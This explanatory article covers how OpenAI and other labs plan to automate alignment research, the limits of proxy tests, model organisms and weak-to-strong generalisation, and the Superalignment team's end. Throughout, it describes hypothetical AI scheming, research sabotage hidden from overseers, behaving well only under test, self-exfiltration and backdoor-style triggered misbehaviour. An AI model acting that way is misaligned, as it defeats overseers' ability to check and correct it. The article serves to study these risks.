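# How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind plan to automate alignment research, and when they expect to test it

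## The timing problem in alignment research

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems do what their developers intend. Developers train modern systems, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, by adjusting billions of numbers until the outputs score well, rather than by writing the systems' behaviour line by line. A good score in training does not guarantee good behaviour afterwards. Models flatter users, make things up, and exploit flaws in the way their developers score them. The problem gets harder as the systems improve. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compares future developers to a chess novice who has to find the mistakes in a grandmaster's play.

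OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to have AI do much of the alignment research. But researchers can answer some alignment questions only by testing systems already capable enough to automate much of AI research. The timing problem is that these tests may become possible just as research speeds up and the systems being tested take it over, which would leave little time to get answers.

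### What the AI systems would do, and why developers want them to

In 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment plan, which aimed to build an automated alignment researcher. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, described the job to the podcaster Daniel Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. Some of it is ordinary machine-learning engineering, which means writing experiments, running them and looking at the results. The rest is deciding what to do, such as which experiment would improve an oversight method or what to work on after finishing a paper. Leike expected AI to take over these tasks one by one while people concentrated on the rest. If people end up doing only 1% of the tasks, the same team can produce roughly a hundred times as much research.

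Automating alignment research is attractive partly because it could speed up the work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems. If that loop takes off while safety work still depends on people, who are slow and scarce, they will probably run out of time. Carlsmith also argues that an AI system able to do alignment research as well as the top human experts is easier to build than an aligned superintelligence. Anyone who could build the superintelligence could also build the AI researcher, and would then have a great deal of help from it.

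In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute sketch how such a programme would run. Copies of one AI system, Agent N, work with human researchers on aligning the next, Agent N+1. Together they estimate the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which joins the workforce that studies Agent N+2. This process, called bootstrapping, requires that the first agent is not scheming and that each increase in ability is small enough for the previous agent to handle.

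### Three moments and the order they come in

For any alignment question, three moments matter. The question becomes testable on real systems once a system has the ability in question and researchers have some way of telling what it did. Automation arrives when AI systems can do most of AI research. Severe harm becomes possible when a failure could, say, let a misaligned system escape human control. Each order has different consequences:

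| Order of arrival | What follows |
| --- | --- |
| Testable, automation, severe harm | People can start on the question at their own pace, and AI can help finish it while mistakes are still cheap. |
| Testable, severe harm, automation | Real tests are possible in time, but people have to do nearly all the work. |
| Automation, testable, severe harm | A real test is possible before the danger, but research is already moving fast, and the best available researchers may be the systems under test. |
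| Automation, severe harm, testable | There is plenty of AI labour, but only indirect evidence until after the danger begins. |
| Severe harm, testable, automation | Every real test involves a system that could already do great damage, and people run the tests largely unaided. |
| Severe harm, automation, testable | The danger comes first, and research then speeds up before anyone can run a real test. |

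The timing problem is worst when alignment research is automated before the questions it studies can be tested. Anthropic gave a reason in 2023 to expect this for some questions, saying that many of its most serious concerns might arise only with near-human-level systems and that progress on them would be difficult or impossible without such systems.

Carlsmith's companion essay, *AI for AI safety* (2025), focuses on what he calls the "sweet spot", a period when AI systems can radically improve safety work but cannot disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. He is unsure there will be one. AI systems could become able to overpower people at the same time as they become able to help them, or even earlier. Capabilities could also advance too quickly for developers to use the sweet spot, or developers could fail to get good work out of their systems. Better safeguards would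 extend it to more capable systems, and slowing capabilities research would make it last longer. Carlsmith thinks there is a case for saving any limited slowdown for this period, though he grants that a developer who races to the edge of danger while promising to stop at the last moment invites scepticism.

A long sweet spot still would not be enough for every question. Some might stay untestable all the way through it.

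### What researchers can and cannot test now

Does a given fix reduce sycophancy, a model's habit of giving way to a user's stated belief instead of sticking to the truth? Researchers can find out today. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for such fixes themselves. For sycophancy, each agent proposed a way of training a small open model, trained it for about half an hour on one chip, and sent it to a separate evaluator. On each benchmark, the evaluator computed

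(trained model's score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score),

which is the share of the possible improvement that the fix achieved. It then took the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a fix that failed to improve any one of them scored zero overall. The researchers kept a further benchmark hidden from the agents and threw out methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. They did the same for nine other failures, and in all ten cases the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The fixes they selected also mostly held up in multi-turn conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour.

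Even here, a good result can be misleading. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can appear when a model trains on a narrow set of bad examples. Three common remedies seemed to work when models were tested with ordinary prompts, but the misbehaviour came back when a prompt resembled the bad training data. However, researchers could discover this at little risk by running more tests on the same models.

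Testing whether an AI system would sabotage the research its overseers give it, when it is better at sabotage than they are, first requires someone to have such a system. The overseers would then have to work out what it did, although by assumption it is better at hiding sabotage than they are at finding it. If they found no sabotage, the system might be honest or might have hidden it successfully.

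*AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, contrasts AI safety with car safety, where a test crash gives a fairly good idea of a real one. Karnofsky compares the AI case to King Lear, who judged his daughters by how they behaved while he still held power. A system that can recognise a test (an ability known as evaluation awareness) could behave well until the stakes are real. Researchers can already test parts of the sabotage question, such as whether reviewers catch errors planted in research, but they cannot yet test the whole of it. As of May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues judged that developers could reliably test alignment solutions only on models weaker than humans, which often give themselves away by stating their intentions or acting in obviously deceptive ways.

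The boundary of what researchers can measure does move. Hubinger and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Model Organisms of Misalignment* that the field had almost no strong evidence about AI systems that actively trick their developers. Three years later, the ten failures that Chen and colleagues could score on benchmarks included deception, power seeking and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). But these benchmarks cover milder forms of the failures. The deception benchmarks, for example, detect when a model under pressure says something it "knows" to be false, which is much less serious than planning to deceive its developers throughout training.

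### Proxy tests and model organisms

Until a real test is possible, researchers rely on proxy tests, which are experiments on weaker or specially built models that stand in for a future system. Many of these use a model organism, a model that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. The term comes from biology, and in the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Evan Hubinger compares the work to studying a disease in mice. He also sees model organisms as a way to test safety cases, the structured arguments a developer would use to show that a system is safe enough to use. A safety case fails this test if its argument would have cleared a model known to be bad.

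In one early proposal from Hubinger and colleagues, researchers label each input as either training or deployment, instruct the model to pursue a bad goal, and then train it to be helpful and honest. They then switch the label to deployment and see whether the bad goal returns. If it does, that shows only that such behaviour is possible, since the researchers came close to instructing the model to behave this way. The same behaviour would be much stronger evidence if it arose in ordinary training, and stronger still if it survived training meant to prevent it.

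An experiment on a model organism can show that a detection method finds the behaviour planted in it. To conclude that the method would also work on a future system, researchers have to assume that the organism resembles that system in whatever respects make the method work. This year two groups of researchers found reasons to doubt that assumption.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, gave small language models three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a fixation on submarines. They trained in each quirk using seven methods and adjusted the training so that the resulting versions showed it about equally often. Tools that read a model's internal activity still found the quirk much more easily in some versions than in others. The tools often did worse when the researchers had blended the quirk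 into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a real flaw might arise. Tests on ordinary model organisms may therefore make the tools look better than they are.

*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found a distortion that can work in the opposite direction, because training a model to misbehave often damages it in unrelated ways. In one published set, the organisms' written reasoning scored 47% on a scale where 100% means indistinguishable from the original model. Wang and colleagues also re-examined 19 organisms from Szablewski and colleagues' study. The logit lens, a tool that translates internal activity into words, worked better on organisms that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). The tool may therefore look worse than it is on a badly damaged organism, so a developer cannot mark down every model organism result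 by a fixed amount. Both groups also used models of only one or two billion parameters, which differ much more from a system more able than its overseers than from today's commercial models.

Developers have to rely on such evidence anyway because they must prepare for some risks before there is clear evidence of them, a problem Google DeepMind calls the evidence dilemma. Collecting more proxy tests helps only to a limited extent because the tests can share a mistaken assumption. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next system is not scheming. If all ten rest on the same mistaken theory of how AI systems behave, they can all be wrong, and treating them as independent evidence produces false confidence.

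### Checking work that people cannot judge alone

As AI systems produce more of the research, someone has to check it. Scalable oversight methods use AI to help people judge work they could not reliably judge alone. Leike argued for this approach in 2023 on the grounds that evaluating alignment research is easier than producing it. In a simple version, one model writes code and another writes a critique of it. A person who would have missed a bug can often confirm it after reading about it in the critique. With the critic's help, the person can then supervise a more capable system on harder work.

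Researchers can also test this by proxy, by planting a subtle flaw in a good answer and measuring how often people find it with and without AI help. Filan raised the possibility that training might produce critiques that merely sound good to people, and that people who rely on them would then reward more of the same. Leike called this a valid concern and proposed measuring it, for instance by deliberately training a deceptive model and seeing whether the oversight caught it. Such a model would be another model organism, so the test would depend on the same uncertain second premise.

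Bowkis and colleagues also object that, although most of these methods break a hard judgement into easier ones, some of the pieces stay hard. One such piece might be judging how much an experiment on a particular model organism reveals about Agent N+1, which experts could well disagree about.

### Which work AI can take over first

In *Three types of automated alignment work*, published in November 2026 by the research organisation Forethought, Owen Cotton-Barratt distinguishes three kinds of work that tend to be grouped together as "automated alignment research". Empirical research means designing and running experiments, given some notion of what to aim for. Conceptual research means working out what to aim for and how to measure it. Direct alignment work means making a particular system more aligned, for example by checking its training data.

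Cotton-Barratt expects empirical research to be automated before conceptual research, because it needs nearly the same skills as capabilities research. He thought AI agents would probably be able to find training methods that raise scores on an alignment benchmark "in the not-too-distant future". The agents that Chen and colleagues ran had already done so in August. Developers have also partly automated direct work by using feedback from AI models to train other models. Conceptual research is harder to automate because it has no reliable signal of progress. Cotton-Barratt counts benchmark design as conceptual research, and judging whether a model organism resembles a future system is conceptual too.

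AI can help run proxy tests faster well before it can be trusted to judge what the results show. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that the faster testing will help make AI's judgement trustworthy, because automated empirical researchers could do a huge amount of work on oversight methods and on how models generalise. Bowkis and colleagues are more doubtful. If a test of honesty does not really measure honesty, training an AI researcher to predict its results will not fix that.

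### A worked example

Suppose a safety question takes 18 months to answer at human pace and the next model is 12 months away. People working alone would finish six months late. If AI speeds up capabilities research fivefold, the next model arrives in 12 ÷ 5 = 2.4 months, and safety research has to run at 18 ÷ 2.4 = 7.5 times the human pace to finish by then.

A fivefold speed-up of safety research would not be enough. The answer would take 3.6 months and arrive 1.2 months late, though delaying the new model by 1.2 months would close the gap. The required speed-up is much larger if AI cannot accelerate some of the work. If a tenth of the original 18 months goes on such work, perhaps on people arguing over whether a proxy is any good, that takes 1.8 of the 2.4 months available. The other 16.2 months of work must then fit into 0.6 months, which requires a 27-fold speed-up. If the work that AI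 cannot accelerate takes more than 2.4 months, no speed-up of the rest is enough.

Capabilities research has its own bottlenecks. Leike pointed out that large training runs usually take a few months, so a new model might not arrive as fast as the arithmetic implies. He also thought that if both fields were automated equally, alignment would benefit more because its research community is so much smaller. But in the comments on the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith agreed it was very possible that capabilities research is inherently easier to automate.

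The example is also optimistic in assuming that work on the question can start today. If answering the question requires the next model, researchers can use the 2.4 months only for preparation and proxy tests. The real test can start only once that model is available, and it has to finish before the developer relies on the model to do research on its successor.

Any plan to automate alignment research therefore has to specify whether testing can start with today's models or must wait for the system whose safety is in doubt. It also has to specify whether people, an earlier AI system, or the system under test will perform the tests.

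## OpenAI's 2023 Superalignment plan

In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu proposed building an AI system that could make progress on alignment faster and better than people can, and letting it take over more and more of the work. By August 2022 OpenAI had decided not to look for a permanent solution to alignment. Leike, Schulman and Wu wrote that nobody knew of a method that would keep working however capable AI became, and that finding one was probably very difficult.

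OpenAI was already using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give more answers like the highly rated ones. People preferred InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT trained with RLHF, to a pretrained model a hundred times its size. But RLHF depends on raters who can tell good answers from bad ones, so OpenAI also trained models to assist the raters. People found 50% more flaws in a model's summaries, on average, when the model wrote critical comments on them. The remaining step was to train models to do alignment research themselves.

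Such a system would need human-level ability only in the relevant fields, so Leike and his co-authors expected it to be easier to align than a general-purpose system. They thought language models suited the job because they already contain a lot of information about human values and do not pursue their own goals by default. The models available in 2022 were not capable enough to contribute much, and OpenAI did not know when later models would be.

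### A team, a deadline and a budget

On 5 July 2023, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, announced in *Introducing Superalignment* a team that would try to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. The team would first build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of compute to run it at scale. OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured to date, which Leike told Filan included both the compute it could already use and the compute it had on order. The team had about 20 people. Leike doubted it would pass 100 before the deadline, and the plan was for AI to supply most of the extra labour.

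In footnotes to the announcement, OpenAI said it had aimed at superintelligence, a harder target than artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people at most work), because it did not know how fast the technology would develop. Solving the problem would include producing evidence and arguments that convinced the machine-learning and safety communities that it had been solved. If the team could not become very confident in its solutions, OpenAI hoped its findings would at least help everyone plan.

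Another footnote lists assumptions, besides people's ability to supervise models, that might fail as models improve. Models might stop generalising well once they are in use. They might learn to detect and undermine supervision during training, which would weaken nearly every test in the plan.

### What the team could test in 2023

The plan had three steps: develop a training method that scales, validate the model it produces, and stress-test the whole process. Researchers could try parts of each step on the models they had.

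OpenAI needed a training method that could provide feedback on tasks people struggle to evaluate. It planned to use AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems, which it called scalable oversight. It also planned to study generalisation, meaning how models trained on tasks people can judge behave on tasks people can't.

Leike described to Filan a way to measure whether an AI assistant passes on the flaws it has detected. Researchers plant flaws in some answers and train a model to tell the flawed answers from the sound ones. They then ask the model for written critiques and count how often these mention the flaw. If the model picks out the flawed answer 90% of the time but mentions the flaw in only 60% of its critiques, the human judge is missing problems that the model could have pointed out. Leike considered a large gap between the two rates very worrying and a small one somewhat reassuring.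 Researchers don't need an expert who knows the right answer, but they must be confident that the planted flaw made the answer worse. The method also assumes that training can draw out whatever the model has detected.

In 2023, the team could run this test on summaries or computer code, but not on a model doing alignment research at a human level, because no such model existed. Leike said the team had tried hard to get useful alignment work out of GPT-4, but that the model wasn't smart enough.

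Validation means finding out whether a trained model is trying to help or only pretending to, perhaps while waiting for a chance to copy itself out of the developer's control (self-exfiltration). Leike wanted to keep the validation tests out of training so that they would provide independent evidence. If developers train a model until it passes a test, a pass is weak evidence.

OpenAI planned to automate the search for bad behaviour and for suspicious activity inside the model. Its researchers had already used GPT-4 to write an explanation of every neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller model. Leike admitted that the explanations generally weren't very good, and that research on model internals had not yet produced a decisive result for language models. As a cross-check, he also proposed training one model with scalable oversight and testing it with generalisation methods, doing the reverse with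 a second model, and comparing their answers. He saw these as two independent attempts at the problem, although they would be less independent if both started from the same pretrained model.

For the stress test, researchers would build deliberately misaligned models, called model organisms, and see whether the rest of the process caught them. Leike wanted to detect these models, not repair them. The team could build them in 2023 as long as the bad goal was harmless, such as getting someone to say a certain catchphrase or running a pointless Python command whenever nobody seemed to be watching. Leike compared this to hiring someone to test a building's security by getting in and shaking your hand. He would not train a model to escape, because it might get good at escaping.

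The most useful result would be how much help the model needed to deceive. If researchers have to give it hints and coach it through its lies, it can't yet deceive consistently. If it needs little help, ordinary training may be close to producing a convincingly deceptive model by accident. But a model organism built from GPT-4 shows only whether the process can catch a deceptive model about as capable as GPT-4, so the full stress test had to wait for a model that could do alignment research.

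### Why Leike wanted a human-level researcher

Leike told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that nobody knew how to align a superintelligence, and that people alive today might never be able to work it out. He thought they only needed to align the next model, which he called GPT-N+1, and he considered that a substantially easier problem.

The rest of the argument is that if people can align GPT-N+1, an AI system as smart as those people should be able to do it too, and developers can bootstrap up to superintelligence by repeating the step. Leike added that developers must be confident at every step that the next model is aligned enough to do alignment research. Otherwise, an error at one step could carry over into the next.

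It is also easier to trade capability for safety in a system for internal use than in a commercial product. A company that makes its chatbot safer but less capable may lose customers to a rival. The automated researcher would have no customers, and the alternative to using it is to hire more people, which is slow. Leike told Filan that he could therefore accept inefficient training if it produced a system he trusted more, since running many copies would make up for much of the inefficiency. He thought a very fast take-off in AI capabilities was reasonably likely, and that keeping up with it might require automated researchers that could do thousands of years of work every week.

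Leike estimated an 85% chance that some version of the plan would succeed, up from about 60% a year earlier. A play-money prediction market put the chance of success within four years at 15%, but Leike pointed out that succeeding by that deadline could be much harder.

The term "human-level" may have made the target sound more modest than it was. That December, members of Leike's team wrote in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) that the first model able to automate alignment research would probably be superhuman in important ways. A model can match people at research overall and still write code that no reviewer can follow, so people would need methods for supervising superhuman work from the start.

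### Whether checking is easier than producing

In 2022 OpenAI expected its human researchers to spend more and more of their time reviewing AI systems' research instead of producing their own. This speeds up research only if reviewing it is much easier than producing it. Leike thought it was, and gave Filan and Wiblin many comparisons. He said that choosing a good smartphone is easier than making one, and that judging whether an employee is doing a good job takes less effort than doing the job. Peer review, he said, takes far less work than the research itself, and some logic puzzles are very hard to solve but have solutions that are quick to check.

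Some of these comparisons support him better than others. A computer can check the solution to a logic puzzle by following a fixed procedure, and someone who buys a phone can find out what it's like by using it. Leike also mentioned sports, where it may be hard to tell whether a move is good when a player makes it, but everyone knows by the end of the game. In alignment research, developers may not find out whether a result is right until after they have relied on it to train or release a new model. Peer review is the closest comparison, and Leike conceded to Wiblin that fake research has sometimes gone undiscovered for decades.

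He also told Filan that he would not treat alignment researchers' judgements as ground truth, because they disagree about so many things. That makes his claim harder to accept, because experts will have trouble reviewing research if they cannot agree on which research is good. Leike proposed giving reviewers AI help and testing this with planted flaws. Planted flaws are a good test of whether reviewers can find a bug in an experiment, but a much weaker test of whether they can tell if the experiment was worth running.

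Even if checking alignment research is always easier than producing it, checking may still be too hard. Reviewers would have to catch the serious errors, including any that the automated researcher had planted on purpose.

### Whether the researcher would be safe to use

Filan asked what problems would be left for the automated researcher to solve, since people would have to align it before they could trust its help. Leike replied that aligning a superintelligence would be a very different job. The automated researcher only has to behave well on a fairly narrow range of research tasks. A superintelligence would work in every field, much faster and on a much larger scale, and developers would want stronger assurance than experiments can provide, perhaps even formal proof. He expected the first automated researchers to begin by finding better ways to align their own successors, not by working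 on superintelligence.

The automated researcher would be useful, but people would have to align the first one without its help. OpenAI had pointed out in 2022 that this might be no easier than aligning AGI. Even the least capable system that could help with alignment research might be too dangerous to use unless it was properly aligned. OpenAI would then get little help from its own systems. As Filan noted, a good alignment researcher has to be creative, plan ahead and understand in detail how AI systems go wrong, and a system with all those abilities sounds dangerous.

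Leike thought only experiments could settle which abilities would arrive first. Developers could measure how well a model lies, how well it breaks security, and whether it could persuade an engineer to leak it, then compare the results with how useful the model is for research. He also said the automated researcher would not need long-term goals. It could do small tasks, such as reading a paper and suggesting the next experiment, and a simple program could combine them.

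Filan objected that choosing the next experiment requires a view of the whole project. Leike replied that developers could put the wider aim in the prompt and have a person judge each suggestion immediately, instead of rewarding the model for how the project turned out four years later. He conceded that it was very unclear whether this kind of training could match training on final results, but said that a less capable automated researcher would be acceptable if only OpenAI used it.

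Judging suggestions one at a time removes one incentive for a model to develop long-term goals. Filan suggested that a language model might also acquire them from its training text, much of which comes from people with long-term plans, such as scientists trying to advance a research programme. A model that learns to predict what they write might learn to plan as they do. Leike thought a model would probably learn this late in training, after many simpler patterns, but he still wanted researchers to check.

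Another risk is that the same kind of system could speed up AI development more than it speeds up alignment. Leike raised this worry in *An MVP for alignment*, a post from March 2022, more than a year before OpenAI announced the team. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* quotes him as saying that machine-learning research might already be getting automated by the time AI contributes significantly to alignment. Leike later told Wiblin that the Superalignment team was not trying to build systems good at machine-learning research. He expected such systems to arrive whatever OpenAI did, and saw the team's job as making them trustworthy enough to use for alignment.

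*Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* rejects the whole approach, calling it an admission of defeat because companies that cannot solve the problem are relying on an untried method to solve it for them. Leike himself told Filan that the plan was "somewhat crazy" because it used AI to solve a problem that building AI creates, but he thought it was the best one available. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a forum post linking to Leike's 2022 proposal, argued that getting good alignment research out of early AI systems mattered about as much as doing the research directly, but that delegation could fail in so many ways that people should also do research in advance.

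The disagreement has lasted because nobody has run a test that would settle it. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, said in a June 2026 interview that AI companies' alignment plans might work. But according to Tom Reed's summary of the interview, he thinks there is still no compelling evidence that the plans will keep working once AI surpasses human level.

### Weak models supervising strong ones

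The Superalignment team released its first paper in December 2023. OpenAI's summary, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), acknowledges that researchers could not directly study people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. They could instead study small models supervising larger ones, hoping the same methods would work when the weak supervisor was a person.

Burns and colleagues began by training a small model on correct answers to a task. They had it label new examples, some of them wrongly, and trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers. Its score was the ceiling, an estimate of the best the large model could do. They then calculated the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

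PGR = (large model trained on weak labels − weak supervisor) ÷ (large model trained on correct answers − weak supervisor)

A PGR of 0 means the large model did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct answers.

In one experiment the weak supervisor was AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, which classified 56.6% of the test images correctly. A stronger vision model scored 74.9% after training on correct labels and 64.2% after training on AlexNet's. Its PGR was therefore

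(64.2 − 56.6) ÷ (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 ÷ 18.3 = 0.415, or 41.5%.

A smaller student had a higher PGR of 57.8% but a lower accuracy of 60.7%, because its ceiling was only 63.7%. So PGR measures how much of a model's ability the weak labels bring out, not how accurate the resulting model is.

The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was trained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. The results depended heavily on the task.

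| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What improved it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 language tasks, such as judging whether an answer is correct | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap in size |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% when the gap was small | Going through models of intermediate size |
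| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the conversations added roughly 10 to 20 points |

The results were weakest on reward modeling, the task closest to alignment training. A reward model predicts people's preferences, and RLHF uses its scores to train an assistant. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They did not test the next stage, in which an assistant trains against the reward model and may learn to exploit its mistakes.

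The large improvement on language tasks came from letting the student disagree with its supervisor. Instead of training it on the weak label alone, the researchers used a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own verdict

For the largest students, α, the weight on the student's own verdict, rose to 0.75 early in training. Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 30% chance of being correct, but the student classifies it as correct, which counts as 1. The target is then 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training pushes the student towards its own verdict. This helps if the student is usually right when its verdict differs from the supervisor's, but it also reinforces confident mistakes. The method also relied on the researchers knowing that about half the answers in each dataset were correct, which they used to decide when the student's verdict should count as a yes.

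Burns and colleagues also tested bootstrapping, the plan's central idea, on a small scale. On chess puzzles, a small model supervised a somewhat larger one, which supervised a larger one, and so on up to the largest. This worked better than having the smallest model supervise the largest directly. In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

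Students with much weaker supervisors often improved at first and then got worse as they learned their supervisors' errors. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 5 points on reward modelling and 15 points on language tasks, but finding that moment required the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the strong model's error that support this. It concludes that the weak model must be reasonably accurate and well calibrated, and that the strong model should not train on the weak model's labels for too long.

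Calculating PGR requires correct answers, which may not exist for superhuman work, so it is a measure for comparing methods on proxy tests. Anthropic used it that way in 2026, when it had AI agents search for better methods.

### How the experiment differs from the real problem

Burns and colleagues described two main differences between their experiment and the real problem, and both could make the results look too good.

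Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think. A model that learns from human judgements could therefore learn to give the answer its supervisor would give, mistakes included, instead of its own best answer. The large models in the experiment were surprisingly bad at imitating the small ones, and the largest copied the fewest mistakes. To see what would happen if imitation were easy, the researchers added the small model's answer to every prompt. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the method that rewards confidence. The best results therefore depended on the large models being bad at imitation, which may not be true of more capable models.

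The language models had also probably seen people doing similar tasks in their training data, so their knowledge may have been unusually easy to bring out. A superhuman model's most important abilities might not resemble anything people have written down. The AlexNet experiment is somewhat reassuring, because the stronger vision models had learned only from unlabelled images and still recovered 41.5% and 57.8% of the gap. But both AlexNet and people could already do that task fairly well.

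Using the method in a real alignment plan would require further assumptions. Burns and colleagues assumed that pretrained models would not initially be deceptive, that weak supervision could bring out a concept such as honesty because it would be natural to the model, and that the concept would survive any further training that relied on it. They also assumed that the gap between supervisor and student would not be too large, suggesting at most a factor of 10,000 in effective compute. They did not think these assumptions were necessarily true, and wanted researchers to test them or find ways around them. One of their suggestions for a closer proxy for humans supervising superhuman models was to have eight- and nine-year-olds supervise the best models then available.

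The first assumption is particularly important because the experiment cannot test it. The students copied some errors and corrected others, but none had a reason to mislead its supervisor. The team would have needed model organisms to study a student that gave honest answers only when it expected someone to check them.

### When the tests would happen

Leike gave Filan a rough schedule. By mid-2025 the team should have a good idea of which techniques would align the automated researcher, and be confident that they would work. By mid-2026 it should have mostly finished building the researcher, if models were capable enough. The final year, to mid-2027, was for aligning superintelligence. The team would have to change the plan if capabilities arrived early, and the project would take longer if they arrived late, though the problem would then be less urgent.

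On this schedule, the team would have had to settle on its methods about a year before the system it planned to use them on was ready. Until then, the team's evidence would come from proxy tests, such as planted flaws, model organisms and weak models supervising strong ones. People would design and run these tests with help from AI. Once a model could automate alignment research, the team would align it with the best methods it had and validate it with the best available evaluations. The model would take over most of the work, including tests on its own successors, only after this validation. Leike wanted people to stay in control even after they could no longer follow everything the AI systems did.

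The first real test would therefore come at about the same time as automated AI research. The plan relied on an assumption stated by Burns and colleagues that somewhat superhuman models would exist for long enough to finish the alignment work before they caused recursive self-improvement or catastrophic damage.

Leike worried about what a company would do if the results of the real test were unclear. In his example, a system could earn a billion dollars a week and most experts think it is probably safe, but the company holds it back for a week because a few experts are still concerned. Their tests are inconclusive, so they ask for another week, and then another, while commercial pressure grows. Filan pointed out that waiting could also be bad for safety if the system would otherwise be doing alignment research, and Leike agreed. He thought the way to avoid such a dilemma was to get very good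 at measuring alignment beforehand.

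## The end of the Superalignment team and OpenAI's plan since then

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, ten months into its planned four years and about a year before Leike had expected to know which methods would work. He and Sutskever left the company in the same week, and OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was moving them to other jobs in the company.

Leike explained his reasons in posts on X. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" at OpenAI, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough compute for its research. Sutskever had stayed away from work since November 2023. That month, as a member of OpenAI's board, he voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned after the staff rebelled. According to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a report for Fortune, Sutskever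 had been the only member of the team with enough influence to win it compute.

Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May and continued working on automated alignment research there. Sutskever co-founded the company Safe Superintelligence in June.

### The promised compute

About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Its compute came from an ordinary budget that the company revised every quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between budget rounds, OpenAI's leaders routinely refused. Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after the attempt to remove Altman, while another said it had existed from the start.

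OpenAI had never defined the promise precisely. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth. The first reading would have given the team four times as much compute as the second. The third makes some sense, because OpenAI planned to need the most compute at the end, to run automated researchers in large numbers. Under that reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little in its first year and still kept the promise. Once it disbanded the team, it seems to have had no way to keep the promise under any reading.

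Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But the sources agreed that the team was short of compute, and Leike had written the same thing under his own name.

In a reply on X, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike for his work and said the company had to keep strengthening its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They wanted a tight feedback loop and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would focus much more on testing the models it was developing, and less on safety methods for more powerful future ones. In a safety update for that week's AI summit in Seoul, OpenAI said safety work had always happened across the company and promised to invest more in it over time.

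All this is evidence about OpenAI's commitment to the plan, but it is very little evidence about whether the plan would have worked. The team published its weak-to-strong experiments in December 2023, but one of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. No model could yet do an alignment researcher's job, so the team never got to align such a model and check the result.

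The plan depended on OpenAI putting safety first when safety competed with its other projects for resources, and this assumption was tested early. Leike had worried about commercial pressure once a system became hugely profitable, but the competition for chips began long before anyone had such a system.

### An intern by 2026 and a researcher by 2028

OpenAI announced new targets on a livestream in October 2025. According to The Information, Jakub Pachocki, who had replaced Sutskever as chief scientist, said the company expected to have AI that could do intern-level research by September 2026 and AI that could do more advanced research by March 2028. OpenAI calls the second system an automated AI researcher.

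| | 2023 plan | Plan as of September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Know which alignment methods work | Mid-2025 | No date given |
| Have AI that can do the research | Mid-2026, if models were capable enough | Intern by September 2026, researcher by March 2028 |
| Solve alignment for superintelligence | July 2027 | No date given |

The 2023 plan's four-year deadline falls in July 2027, eight months before the automated AI researcher is due. If OpenAI meets its new target exactly, it will begin using the automated researcher to help align superintelligence in March 2028. OpenAI has not set a date for finishing that work.

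The new system is also meant to do more than alignment research. Leike said in 2023 that his team was not trying to build AI that was good at machine-learning research. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) describes a single system that would advance both deep learning and alignment under human supervision. OpenAI reasons that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher.

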